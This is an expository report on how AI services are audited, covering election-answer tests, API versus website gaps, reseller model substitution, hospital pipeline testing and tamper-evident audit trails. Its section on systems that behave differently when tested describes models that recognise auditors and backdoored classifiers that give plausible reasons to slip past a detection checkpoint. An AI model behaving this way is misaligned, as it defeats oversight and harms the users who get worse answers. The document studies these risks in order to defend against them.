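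BAFA's advantage over stratified sampling was smaller when the researchers allowed an average error of 0.05. It then needed 148 queries for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 212 for stratified sampling. An error of 0.02 is as large as the smallest gaps on that system, so 340 queries would not always be enough to establish that a gap exists.

BAFA also needs considerable computing power and a large collection of texts with known correct answers and group labels. Its range is less reliable when the small models differ greatly from the system they imitate. Hartmann and colleagues stress that a result covers one measure, on one collection of texts, at one moment, and that a system with a small gap can still do serious harm. They prefer reporting a range to the pass-or-fail verdict that Cen and Alur's approach produces. If a regulator needs a verdict, they suggest failing a system only when the whole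 range is above the legal limit.

Queries can also give hints about what a model was trained on. This matters because a model trained on a public test may score well from memory. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict the next word of a document with and without extracts from similar documents. The extracts usually help if the document is unfamiliar, but tend to interfere with the prediction if the model has memorised it.

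The extracts change the prediction at only about one position in ten, so the method selects 16 promising positions in each of 100 documents. This takes at most 3,200 queries (100 × 16 × 2). On 11 open models whose training data is known, the method gave a collection from the training data a higher score than an unseen one 95% of the time. Three earlier query-only methods did so 56% to 73% of the time, and the best method that used the model's word probabilities did so 96% of the time.

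The method worked much less well on the five more advanced models that Lau and colleagues tested in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so their results were unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the scores did not clearly separate texts that were probably in the training data from texts published in 2026. One likely reason is that advanced models predict familiar text well with or without help, which leaves little change to measure. The method also depends on prefilling, which some providers no longer offer.

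Lau and colleagues conclude that queries alone cannot prove that a developer trained a model on particular data. An auditor of the housing assistant can largely avoid this problem by writing new questions and keeping them private.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

All these results assume that the system treats an auditor like any other user. If it doesn't, sending more queries won't help. An auditor who asks the housing assistant 10,000 questions and sees no failures can normally exclude failure rates above 0.03%. But if the assistant can recognise the auditor and answer differently, the same test puts no limit on the failure rate for residents.

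An auditor could miss flaws if a developer has corrected the answers to known test questions, or if an operator sends the auditor's requests to a better model than the one residents get. The model itself might also respond to signs of a test. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which advanced models behaved differently during evaluations.

Experiments from 2026 show that ordinary testing can easily miss such conditions. In AuditBench, the model that praised Anthropic's researchers seemed normal to everyone else. For *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) trained two small language models to classify texts correctly unless a text contained a hidden trigger. The models classified 84% to 97% of ordinary texts correctly, but gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 98.7% of texts with the trigger.

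Liu and Zou then tried to catch these attacks with a checkpoint on incoming requests. It asks the model for a short reason along with its label and compares the reason's wording with the original text. A poor match suggests that something other than the text's content determined the label. In 37 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, fewer than 2% of attacks got through, and the checkpoint wrongly rejected less than 4% of ordinary texts. In the worst case, half the attacks got through.

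The check did much worse when the attacker also trained the model to give plausible reasons. Even with a cutoff that rejected 10% of ordinary texts, 69% to 92% of attacks got through. A more elaborate version, which tested whether the model's quoted evidence supported its label, still let through 46% to 63%.

The checkpoint had a big advantage over an auditor testing before release because it received the texts that contained the trigger. The auditor would have to guess the trigger, and cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors no efficient search will find it. This is a good reason to keep checkpoints running after release. However, the researchers in both 2026 studies trained the models to behave this way, so the results don't show how often models learn to recognise tests by themselves.

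An auditor can make test requests harder to recognise by writing them in the style of real ones and sending them from ordinary accounts at ordinary times. With pipeline access, the auditor can also check that test requests went through the same model, system prompt and filters as real ones. The auditor can then run the same checkpoint on test traffic and real traffic. If an LLM judge flags 2% of answers to the auditor but 8% of answers to residents who asked similar questions, the assistant may be treating the auditor differently. Similar rates would be weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the judge may miss the failures that only residents see.

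## What outside audits of live services have found

Journalists, nonprofits and academics often audit commercial chatbots with no more access than a customer has. They can't see the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the filters, but they test the service people use, or something close to it. Others can check the wrong answers they report.

### Voting information before the 2026 US midterms

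Voting rules suit this kind of test because officials publish the right answers and a mistake can keep someone from voting. In 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and the AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete searches. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for Congress and state governor, according to the group's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

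In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. IFPG judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers had wrong or outdated facts, as did about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every service answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any one service.

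The announcement does not state who graded the answers or how many answers the October sample contained, so readers can't correct the rates for grading errors or calculate their margins of error. IFPG promised to publish its full methodology with a final report in November.

The cause of the errors is also unclear. An outdated deadline could come from an old web page or from the model's training data. The services listed their sources, which gave the researchers a clue that query-only auditors often lack. Of nearly 1.6 million citations, 17% were to local and regional news outlets, 11% to national ones and under 5% to campaign websites. When the questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. But a citation only identifies the page a service credited, not everything its search returned or the passage that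 produced a wrong date.

The test also doesn't show how many voters received wrong answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and only some of those would have been about deadlines or polling places. Anthropic expected the share to rise as Election Day approached. Some voters who got a wrong date would also have checked it on an official website, which the test didn't measure.

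### Why published error rates run from 5% to 90%

Several other groups have tested chatbots on elections. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Experts judged over 12,500 answers, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of those experts. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in 2026. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), a panel of experts rated the answers.

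| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, all questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| The same test, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| The same test, voting logistics | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| The same test, election questions | A problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
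| Voter guides reported by Wilkins | Basic information wrong | Up to 48% |
| Proof News | Inaccurate, according to most of the raters | About half |
| States United | Did not connect the voter with authoritative information | Over half |

Forum AI's two figures describe the same answers. An answer with every fact right can still fail the broader test by citing a poor source, which is a legitimate complaint but a different problem from giving the wrong date. States United's measure counts omissions, so a correct answer could fail for not mentioning the state's election website. These rates can differ without any of them being wrong, but someone comparing headlines might conclude that chatbots had become several times worse between October and November.

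### The developer interface and the website

The companies often object that auditors tested the wrong thing. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported that Anthropic said, in response to the IFPG test, that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (API). IFPG answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. In 2024, Meta called the Proof News analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used an API, which the public does not use.

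The objection is reasonable in principle, since an API request may bypass the website's system prompt, filters and search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much difference this makes. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the website, five times by each route. The prompts came from nine benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They sent matching requests within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to affect only one route. Software graded the answers, and human reviewers agreed with 98.7% of the 1,280 verdicts they checked.

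The systems were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API than through the website, and their answers varied less from run to run. The gap differed greatly between tests, reaching 28 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on sycophancy, while on some other tests systems did better through the website. In two cases, the ranking of two systems from the same company depended on whether they were tested through the API or the website.

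| Test | System | Score through the API | Score on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The bias test had only 200 questions, so GPT 5.4 Thinking's 1.3-point lead through the API could be due to chance. Even so, an auditor who ranked the two OpenAI systems by their API scores would have recommended GPT 5.4 Thinking, which did worse on the website.

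Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts reduced the average gap between the two, regardless of direction, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight trials. An outsider therefore can't close the gap by copying the visible settings. The researchers could not confirm that the website and the API used the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from differences between versions.

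Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found much larger differences in how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable users. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a person with delusions, conspiracy beliefs or pseudoscientific theories. Half of the conversations took place on the website, with research assistants copying every message across by hand. Two research assistants rated each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

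With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, and the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation describes both API models as versions for evaluating the website's behaviour. The two assistants' ratings correlated only moderately (0.52 on the overall measure), but the main results held with either assistant's ratings. The experiment used 14 opening prompts and a simulated user, so although it shows that the API and website differ, it doesn't measure how often real conversations go wrong.

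GPT-4o has the kind of gap Anthropic described, with a safeguard that works on the website but is almost missing from the API. But most of the differences Wang and colleagues measured favoured the API. They switched off web search, or told Gemini not to use it, and voting questions depend heavily on search. Neither study can be used to predict which route would do better on those questions, so IFPG's own check on the web interface is the best available evidence. IFPG could settle the matter by reporting error rates for both routes on the same questions.

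### Spanish-speaking voters

In September, IFPG began asking four of its questions in Spanish as well, in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Dividing the Spanish answer rate (68%) by the English one (86%), as in a parity test, gives a ratio of 0.79. This would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule, which US regulators wrote for hiring rather than chatbots.

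The questions were the same, so the gap can't come from Spanish speakers asking harder ones. It could come from a filter that works badly in Spanish, a search that finds too few Spanish pages, or deliberate caution about a language the company has tested less. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. That fits a problem with the search, but a model can also answer in Spanish from an English page. The harm is also hard to judge. A refusal that sends someone to an official website is better than a wrong deadline, and the announcement has no separate error rate for the Spanish answers that voters did receive.

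Companies also test their own models for bias, but they tend to test for different things than outside auditors do. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten audits that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had published of their own models. In 17 of the audits' 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination, the company assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material.

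Ordinary requests can produce biased output. In one example, the prompt asked for a story about a star student who mentors a struggling one. The model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student. Some stories will cast Maria that way by chance, so an auditor would have to count who gets which part over many stories. Testing whether the model refuses to write racist jokes would not reveal the pattern. Outside auditors can begin with what customers ask, as IFPG did with its search suggestions.

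### Foreign propaganda

An outsider can test only some kinds of attack on a live service, because a successful break-in could expose other customers' data. Propaganda is easier to study, because the auditor can check whether chatbots repeat a false story that a hostile government has already published.

In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. Gemini, for instance, traced one claim to a Russian campaign to deflect blame for a military strike. The remaining quarter can include answers that challenged a story without fully debunking it, so it doesn't measure how often propaganda succeeded. When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only failures to challenge the story at all.

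The result shows what users would have seen, but not whether a filter, a search that found a good fact-check or the model's own knowledge was responsible. The difference matters for stories too new to have been debunked, because a chatbot that relies on finding fact-checks would do much worse on them. The test also doesn't cover attackers who hide instructions in a web page, so the council would learn little from it about hostile comments in its housing documents.

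### Whether a service runs the model it names

An audit of a named model is worth little if a different model gave the answers. This is a particular risk with resellers, which pass customers' requests on to the developers of popular models. Because customers see only the text of the answers, a reseller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model without telling them.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one by asking about facts at the edge of what a model knows. Almost every model knows the boiling point of water, so that question does not distinguish them. If a fact is too obscure, even the same model gives a different answer each time. The test uses questions between these extremes, which one model consistently answers the same way and other models often answer differently. For GPT-5.4,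 one such question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer is 126 °C. The stored answer need not be correct, only stable, because the test measures agreement with the official service rather than accuracy.

The auditor first collects a few hundred of these questions from the official service, then asks them again to see how often its answers differ from the earlier ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.3%, or about 3 of 224. Because that figure is uncertain, the auditor uses the highest rate consistent with it at 99% confidence, about 4.4%, and calculates from that rate how many mismatches an honest reseller could produce by chance. With 224 usable answers, the test would flag a reseller at 16 or more mismatches, or 7%.

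To measure false alarms, Fang and colleagues tested 16 official services against themselves, and the method flagged none. In September 2026 they repeated this with new questions and 28 services, again without a false alarm. If all 44 trials are treated as independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6%. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price range. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which the replacement was more expensive, but few resellers would have a reason to make those.

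Honest resellers may add their own instructions or retrieve documents, which can look like a change of model. When Fang and colleagues varied these conditions, their method raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while four other methods raised between 6 and 29. IRIS, from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), raised the fewest of those four, with 6. It looks for patterns in how a model generates random items. Fang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and had to adapt the other methods to the task, so the results may favor their own method.

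They then tested 28 services on six reselling platforms, and seven did not match the official version. Even at a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, testing 28 genuine services would produce only about two mismatches. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, which are among the most expensive, although two of those six were close to the threshold. On one platform, the service sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official model on 48% of the questions, while the official model differed from itself on 4%. The services sold as GPT-5.4 matched the official version on all six platforms.

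A wider sample included seven platforms that each sold the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Opus 4.6 failed on five platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. One would expect this pattern if resellers were cutting costs, but Fang and colleagues don't accuse anyone of fraud, because a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. It also doesn't show that customers got worse answers to their own questions.

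A reseller that uses a cheaper model for only a small share of requests is harder to catch. With two rounds of questions, KBF detected partial substitution 95% of the time only when the cheaper model handled at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a newer method to detect a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, and their test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services they tried. A dishonest reseller can still try to evade detection by recognising test questions and sending them to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which providers evaded detection this way and by substituting at random. KBF makes test questions harder to recognise because an auditor can generate new ones for each audit and phrase them like ordinary requests,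 but Fang and colleagues do not guarantee detection if a reseller recognises every question.

### How long a result stays true

Honest providers also change their services, often without announcing it. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the proportions had roughly reversed under the same model name. Differences between the two test runs may explain some of the change, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so an update to GPT-5 is the more likely explanation. A regulator who relied on the August audit in October would have badly misjudged the service.

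Publishing an audit can make its results out of date. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch tested Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models with 817 prompts about three German state elections. It sent the companies its findings on the two elections of 1 September, then used the third, on 22 September, to check for changes. Only Microsoft's outputs had changed. Microsoft also told NPR in 2026 that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so IFPG's figure of one wrong answer in four may no longer apply. Since a company may have corrected only the answers the auditors reported, a repeat audit needs new questions as well as the old ones.

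A cheap identity test can miss some updates to a service. KBF costs at most 67 cents per run for the models Fang and colleagues priced, but they designed it to ignore changes in instructions so that honest resellers would pass. A test like this would probably have missed Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short, which changed the product without changing the model. To learn whether an old result still holds, the auditor has to ask the original questions again several times and see whether the answers have changed by more than they vary within a day.

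## Reports from organisations that tested inside their own pipelines

Outside auditors can report that a chatbot gave a wrong voting deadline, but they usually can't tell which stage of the system introduced the error. The organisations that run these systems can, but they rarely publish their findings. In Singapore, a group of these organisations let specialist firms test their systems and publicly describe the methods.

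### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that each had a generative AI application. The applications included an airport's virtual concierge, a service that checks suspected scams and a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients. Sixteen of the 17 were already in use, seven of them only in beta or by a limited group. A person reviewed the output in 12 of the 17. The tester could not be the organisation that built or ran the application, and had to test the whole application rather than only its model.

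Deciding what to test took so long that little time remained for testing, so most firms ran only a few hundred test cases. The checkers included an LLM judge for 14 of the applications and human reviewers for 13.

One of the pilot's four recommendations was to "look under the hood", meaning to test at points inside the pipeline as well as at the end. The foundation says interim tests provide a second check on the final score, help find the cause of a bad answer, and can often use a simple rule instead of an LLM judge. Because interim testing takes more effort, the foundation recommends it mainly for high-stakes uses.

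The foundation considers interim tests necessary for agents, but the pilot provides little evidence on this. Only three of the applications used a model to direct an agent's work, and the foundation's worked example of testing an agent step by step came from outside the pilot. One of the three was Checkmate, a fact-checking service that the testing firm Advai attacked. Knowing what each step passed to the next helped Advai refine its attacks, so it would also help a real attacker.

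The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows which tests were practical and what hindered testing, but not how many faults the interim tests found or how many of those faults the final answers would also have revealed.

### A hospital's report summariser

The most detailed example of interim testing comes from Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore. Its application summarises a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed, then recommends follow-up based on US guidelines, including when the patient should be examined again. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital wanted to use the application widely without having a person check every summary.

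Before the pilot, the hospital scored its summaries with a popular open-source metric. Such a metric may weight every claim equally, although a wrong number of polyps (growths in the bowel) can make an otherwise good summary dangerous. The consulting company SoftServe therefore tested the facts and the recommendation separately. Hospital staff and medical specialists prepared eight correct facts and a correct recommendation for each of about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe also coded the guidelines as a decision tree to calculate which recommendation followed from any set of facts.

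A simplified rule, invented for this example, shows how the checks differ. Suppose patients should return in three years if they have at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more, and in seven years otherwise. A patient has three polyps, the largest 12 mm, so the correct answer is three years.

| What happens | Do the facts match the specialist's? | Does the recommendation follow from the application's own facts? | Does the recommendation match the specialist's? |
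|---|---|---|---|
| The application counts two polyps and recommends three years | No | Yes | Yes |
| It reads 12 mm as 2 mm and recommends seven years | No | Yes | No |
| It reads everything correctly but recommends seven years | Yes | No | No |
| It reads 12 mm as 2 mm but still recommends three years | No | No | Yes |
| It makes no mistake, but SoftServe's code omits the rule about size | Yes | No | Yes |

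An auditor who checked only the final recommendation would find two of the four faults in the application and could not tell them apart. One is a reading error, which the hospital might fix by giving the model more examples of medical abbreviations. Those examples wouldn't fix the other fault, which is a failure to apply the guidelines.

A miscount that makes no difference to this patient could change the recommendation for another. If the application counted four small polyps instead of five, the patient would return four years late. The testers saw correct recommendations based on incorrect facts. They suggest that several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so one mistake doesn't always change it. A correct answer also hides an error when the housing assistant gives the right savings limit without finding the right page.

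The testers also found a few unusual cases that their code didn't cover, such as the one in the table's last row. Running the specialists' facts through the code would expose such a gap, because the code's result would differ from the specialists' recommendation. SoftServe planned to check the specialists' answers for consistency but didn't do so during the pilot.

The application originally produced a paragraph of text, so the hospital changed the prompt to make it list the eight facts in a fixed format. The tests therefore apply to the changed version. The model also appears to have produced the facts and the recommendation in the same response, in which case the listed facts may not be the ones it used to reach its recommendation. A pipeline in which the model extracted the facts and ordinary code applied the guidelines would remove this doubt, but the hospital's platform can't run such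 code without considerable extra work.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the results confidential. Even a perfect score on 100 reports would rule out only error rates above about 3%, and the testers acknowledge that 100 reports can't represent the variety of real ones. Accuracy on individual facts can also make whole reports seem more reliable than they are. If the application gets each fact right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight facts right in only 85% of reports (0.98⁸).

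### When testers can't see the search

A second pair of companies tested a search stage separately. Unique, a Swiss company, makes an assistant that helps bankers research investments. The AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) describes how QuantPi, a German testing company, tested the assistant's answers and its search. QuantPi retrieved ten passages per question and calculated three measures. One was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, averaged across questions. If that passage comes first, second and fourth for three questions, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 3, or 0.58.

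After the tests, QuantPi judged that a different measure was the most suitable. This measure is the share of words in the expected answer that also appear in a retrieved passage. QuantPi chose it partly because the test data might have been flawed. The measure ignores word order, so a passage could score well and mean the opposite of the expected answer. Choosing a measure after seeing the scores also makes it easier to pick one that makes the system look good, so the choice needs to be confirmed on new data. The companies themselves describe their results as having low statistical significance, since they had only 200 samples. They also couldn't judge whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad, because they had no comparable system.

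The firm Verify AI had less access. It could see only the final answers of the road safety chatbot it tested. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that the causes of invented statements were hard to establish without seeing what the chatbot had retrieved.

Across the pilot, the main obstacles were as follows.

| Obstacle | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or creating suitable test data | 13 |
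| Access to the application's API, or its speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security | 5 |
| No detailed traces from inside the pipeline | 4 |
| Access to specialists | 4 |
| Results that changed when a test was repeated | 3 |

Missing traces affected nearly a quarter of the applications, even though their operators had volunteered for testing. Some operators didn't want to reveal their designs, and Unique and QuantPi also mention a lack of time and resources. An operator that doesn't store traces can't supply them later, so someone has to decide to keep them before anything goes wrong.

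### What went wrong in 150 production incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components. They sorted the causes into 23 failure modes in five categories.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | A search index that is out of date or no longer matches the queries |
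| Generation | 31 | Invented statements after the model receives irrelevant text |
| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that delays everything waiting for it |
| Coordination between components | 28 | Endless retries |
| Data passed between components | 24 | Values converted to the wrong type |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, but the software kept encoding users' questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of passages and the language model still wrote fluent answers, so nobody noticed for nine days, until a user complained.

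Paul and Nandy use the term "silent degradation" for failures in which the output is wrong but every routine health check passes. They found it in 51% of the incidents. It took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. These figures are a good argument for checking content between stages, but they depend heavily on how the incidents were selected.

Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from public reports about 12 open-source projects, mainly LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build such systems. The other 53 came from a few companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, so the collection can't be used to compare the frequency of failures between components with that of single-model failures. Each also needed a documented cause and either a visible effect on users or an alert to staff. Those rules leave out failures that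 nobody noticed or managed to explain, so silent degradation may be more common than the 51% reported and last longer than 4.2 days. The two researchers agreed closely on how to classify the incidents (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they reached that level after two rounds of resolving their differences.

At least one incident can't have happened quite as described. Paul and Nandy write that an equality test failed because passing data between two programs changed a threshold from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001. Python and TypeScript, the languages involved, normally store both values as the same number, so the test would have succeeded. A different rounding error may have caused the failure.

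### How well quality gates worked

Paul and Nandy also planted faults in a test system with six components, one fault for each of the 23 failure modes. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without several protective measures.

| Measure | What it does | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quality gate | Tests content between stages | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 milliseconds per request (median) |
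| Semantic validator | Tests whether an output makes sense for the request | Caught 81% of errors that format checks missed | 80–150 milliseconds |
| Typed interface | Requires data to have the right type at each handover | 92% fewer failures in passing data | 5–15 milliseconds per handover |
| Circuit breaker | Stops using a component that keeps failing | Failures spread to 0.4 other components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds, but 30 seconds of fallback answers once it trips |
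| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and usage limits | 28% of simultaneous requests affected, down from 78% | 18% more memory at peak |

The quality gates are closest to the checkpoints an auditor would use. The first required the retrieved passages' average similarity to the question to exceed 0.62. The second tested whether the answer agreed with those passages. The first gate would have caught the company's mismatched index, since similarity had fallen to 0.41. Neither would necessarily catch a false deadline that the housing assistant took from an old page.

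The study gives no false-alarm rate for the gates, so an operator can't tell how many of the gates' flags would be real faults. The 73% comes from the test system, not from the 150 incidents. Because each failure mode had one scenario, a rare fault counted as much as a common one. The published margin of 6 percentage points reflects variation between trials of the chosen faults, and is little guide to results with different faults or on a different system. Paul and Nandy describe the figures as indicative and note that larger systems may fail in other ways.

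They report that combining at least three measures reduced the average recovery time from 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone to 8.4 minutes. Many operators already use simple protections, such as retrying a failed request after a delay, so their improvement would probably be smaller.

Paul and Nandy suggest running most quality gates in the background when speed matters. These gates would record bad answers without delaying good ones, and only high-stakes outputs would have to wait for a check.

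### What a trace must record to serve as evidence

Developers usually keep traces to fix faults, and can delete or change them at will. An auditor investigating a complaint needs a record that the operator can't secretly rewrite. It should also show who approved each change, which an ordinary trace leaves out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record of both the technical events and the decisions behind them.

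They give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions it had and who approved it. This information is often scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. Their proposal would require roughly the following for the housing assistant's false deadline.

| Auditor's question | What the record needs |
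|---|---|
| What did the model receive and write? | The question, passages and draft, or a secure reference to them |
| Which system produced the answer? | The versions of the model, system prompt, index and filters, with their settings |
| What had changed? | A dated entry for every change |
| Who allowed it? | Approvals and exceptions, with the person responsible, the reason and any conditions |
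| Has anyone altered the record? | A hash for every entry, and preferably a digital signature |

A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different code. In the proposed record, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

Hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes the deadline in entry 50, the hash stored with that entry no longer matches its contents. Recalculating that hash would break the link to entry 51, and so on to the end of the chain. An auditor can detect the change by recalculating the whole chain.

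The chain is weaker against the operator, who can change entry 50 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries. In both cases, the remaining chain is consistent. If the operator regularly sends the latest hash to an independent party, any later rewriting of earlier entries becomes detectable, but even then the chain cannot reveal an event that the operator never recorded. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services as an option, but their demonstration software uses only the basic chain.

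Even a complete and unaltered record shows only the order of events. If the council replaced its index on Monday and false deadlines appeared on Tuesday, the new index is a likely cause, but the auditor still has to rerun the question with the old index to check. Ojewale and colleagues make the same distinction between sequence and cause. They show that the software is easy to add to common tools, but they have not tested whether it helps auditors reach better conclusions.

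### What accountants ask for

Accountants have long experience deciding when a company may rely on an automated process. COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a framework for internal control, the checks that keep a company's operations and reports reliable. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) extends the framework to generative AI.

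The guidance advises companies to treat outputs as claims that need validation. For uses with a significant impact, it recommends keeping enough information for an investigation, such as logs of prompts, outputs and system messages, and the model's version and settings. Prompts and connections to document collections count as controlled settings, so changes need approval and the previous version must be recoverable. The person who configures the system should not also approve its outputs.

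COSO usefully distinguishes between using AI and relying on it. Suppose a model matches accounting entries to invoices. If a manager approves the matches after seeing only the model's output, the company is relying on the model, and its evidence must meet the usual standard for financial controls. If an employee repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample, the company may need less evidence about the model. By the same reasoning, a hospital that stops checking every summary by hand needs much stronger evidence that its summariser works.

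In one of COSO's examples, a company used a tool to find termination clauses in contracts. The tool worked well on clean documents but did much worse on scanned faxes, so the company began sending uncertain cases to a person. Through quarterly monitoring, it later found that an update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and it restored the old version within 24 hours. COSO doesn't name the company or give error rates, so the example illustrates a control but doesn't show how well it works.

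Comparing the outputs of independent models to detect errors, as COSO suggests, may miss errors that the models share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges from three different companies mostly repeated the same wrong answers. Checking a model's output with ordinary code, as SoftServe did and COSO also suggests, is less likely to have this problem.

### Pipelines that cross organisations

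Most of this advice assumes that one organisation controls the pipeline, but the hospital's summariser involved at least three. The hospital wrote the prompt, a government team ran the platform, and the model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party usually sees and controls only its own part. A fault that arises from the combination of parts may therefore be invisible to all of them.

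They call the accumulated effect of these interactions a cascade, and want auditors to study it directly. Testing each component separately isn't enough, because one component's output can determine which component runs next. Two safety instructions from different companies might also conflict, even if each works well alone. Agents make this harder, since they may choose their tools while running and so assemble a different pipeline for each request.

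Experiments support part of this argument. Lukassen and colleagues, for instance, found that how much a better search helped depended on which model received the results. The incidents Paul and Nandy describe also show that interactions cause failures.

Combinations of components are difficult to test because they multiply quickly. A pipeline with five components and three versions of each has 243 configurations (3⁵). Testing each one on 200 questions would take 48,600 runs, and agents could have far more configurations. In practice, an auditor would have to start with the combinations that real requests use most, which takes traces to identify, and add those where a failure would do the most harm.

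### Effort, privacy and dependence on the operator

The tests in Singapore took fairly little time and money. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds. The hospital and SoftServe spent about 30 hours. Unique and QuantPi spent 76 hours, only four of them specialists' time, and paid $3.60 to run the model. But these were small trials. Busy specialists would have to label new cases whenever the prompt or the guidelines changed, and the hospital and SoftServe struggled to get that help even during the pilot.

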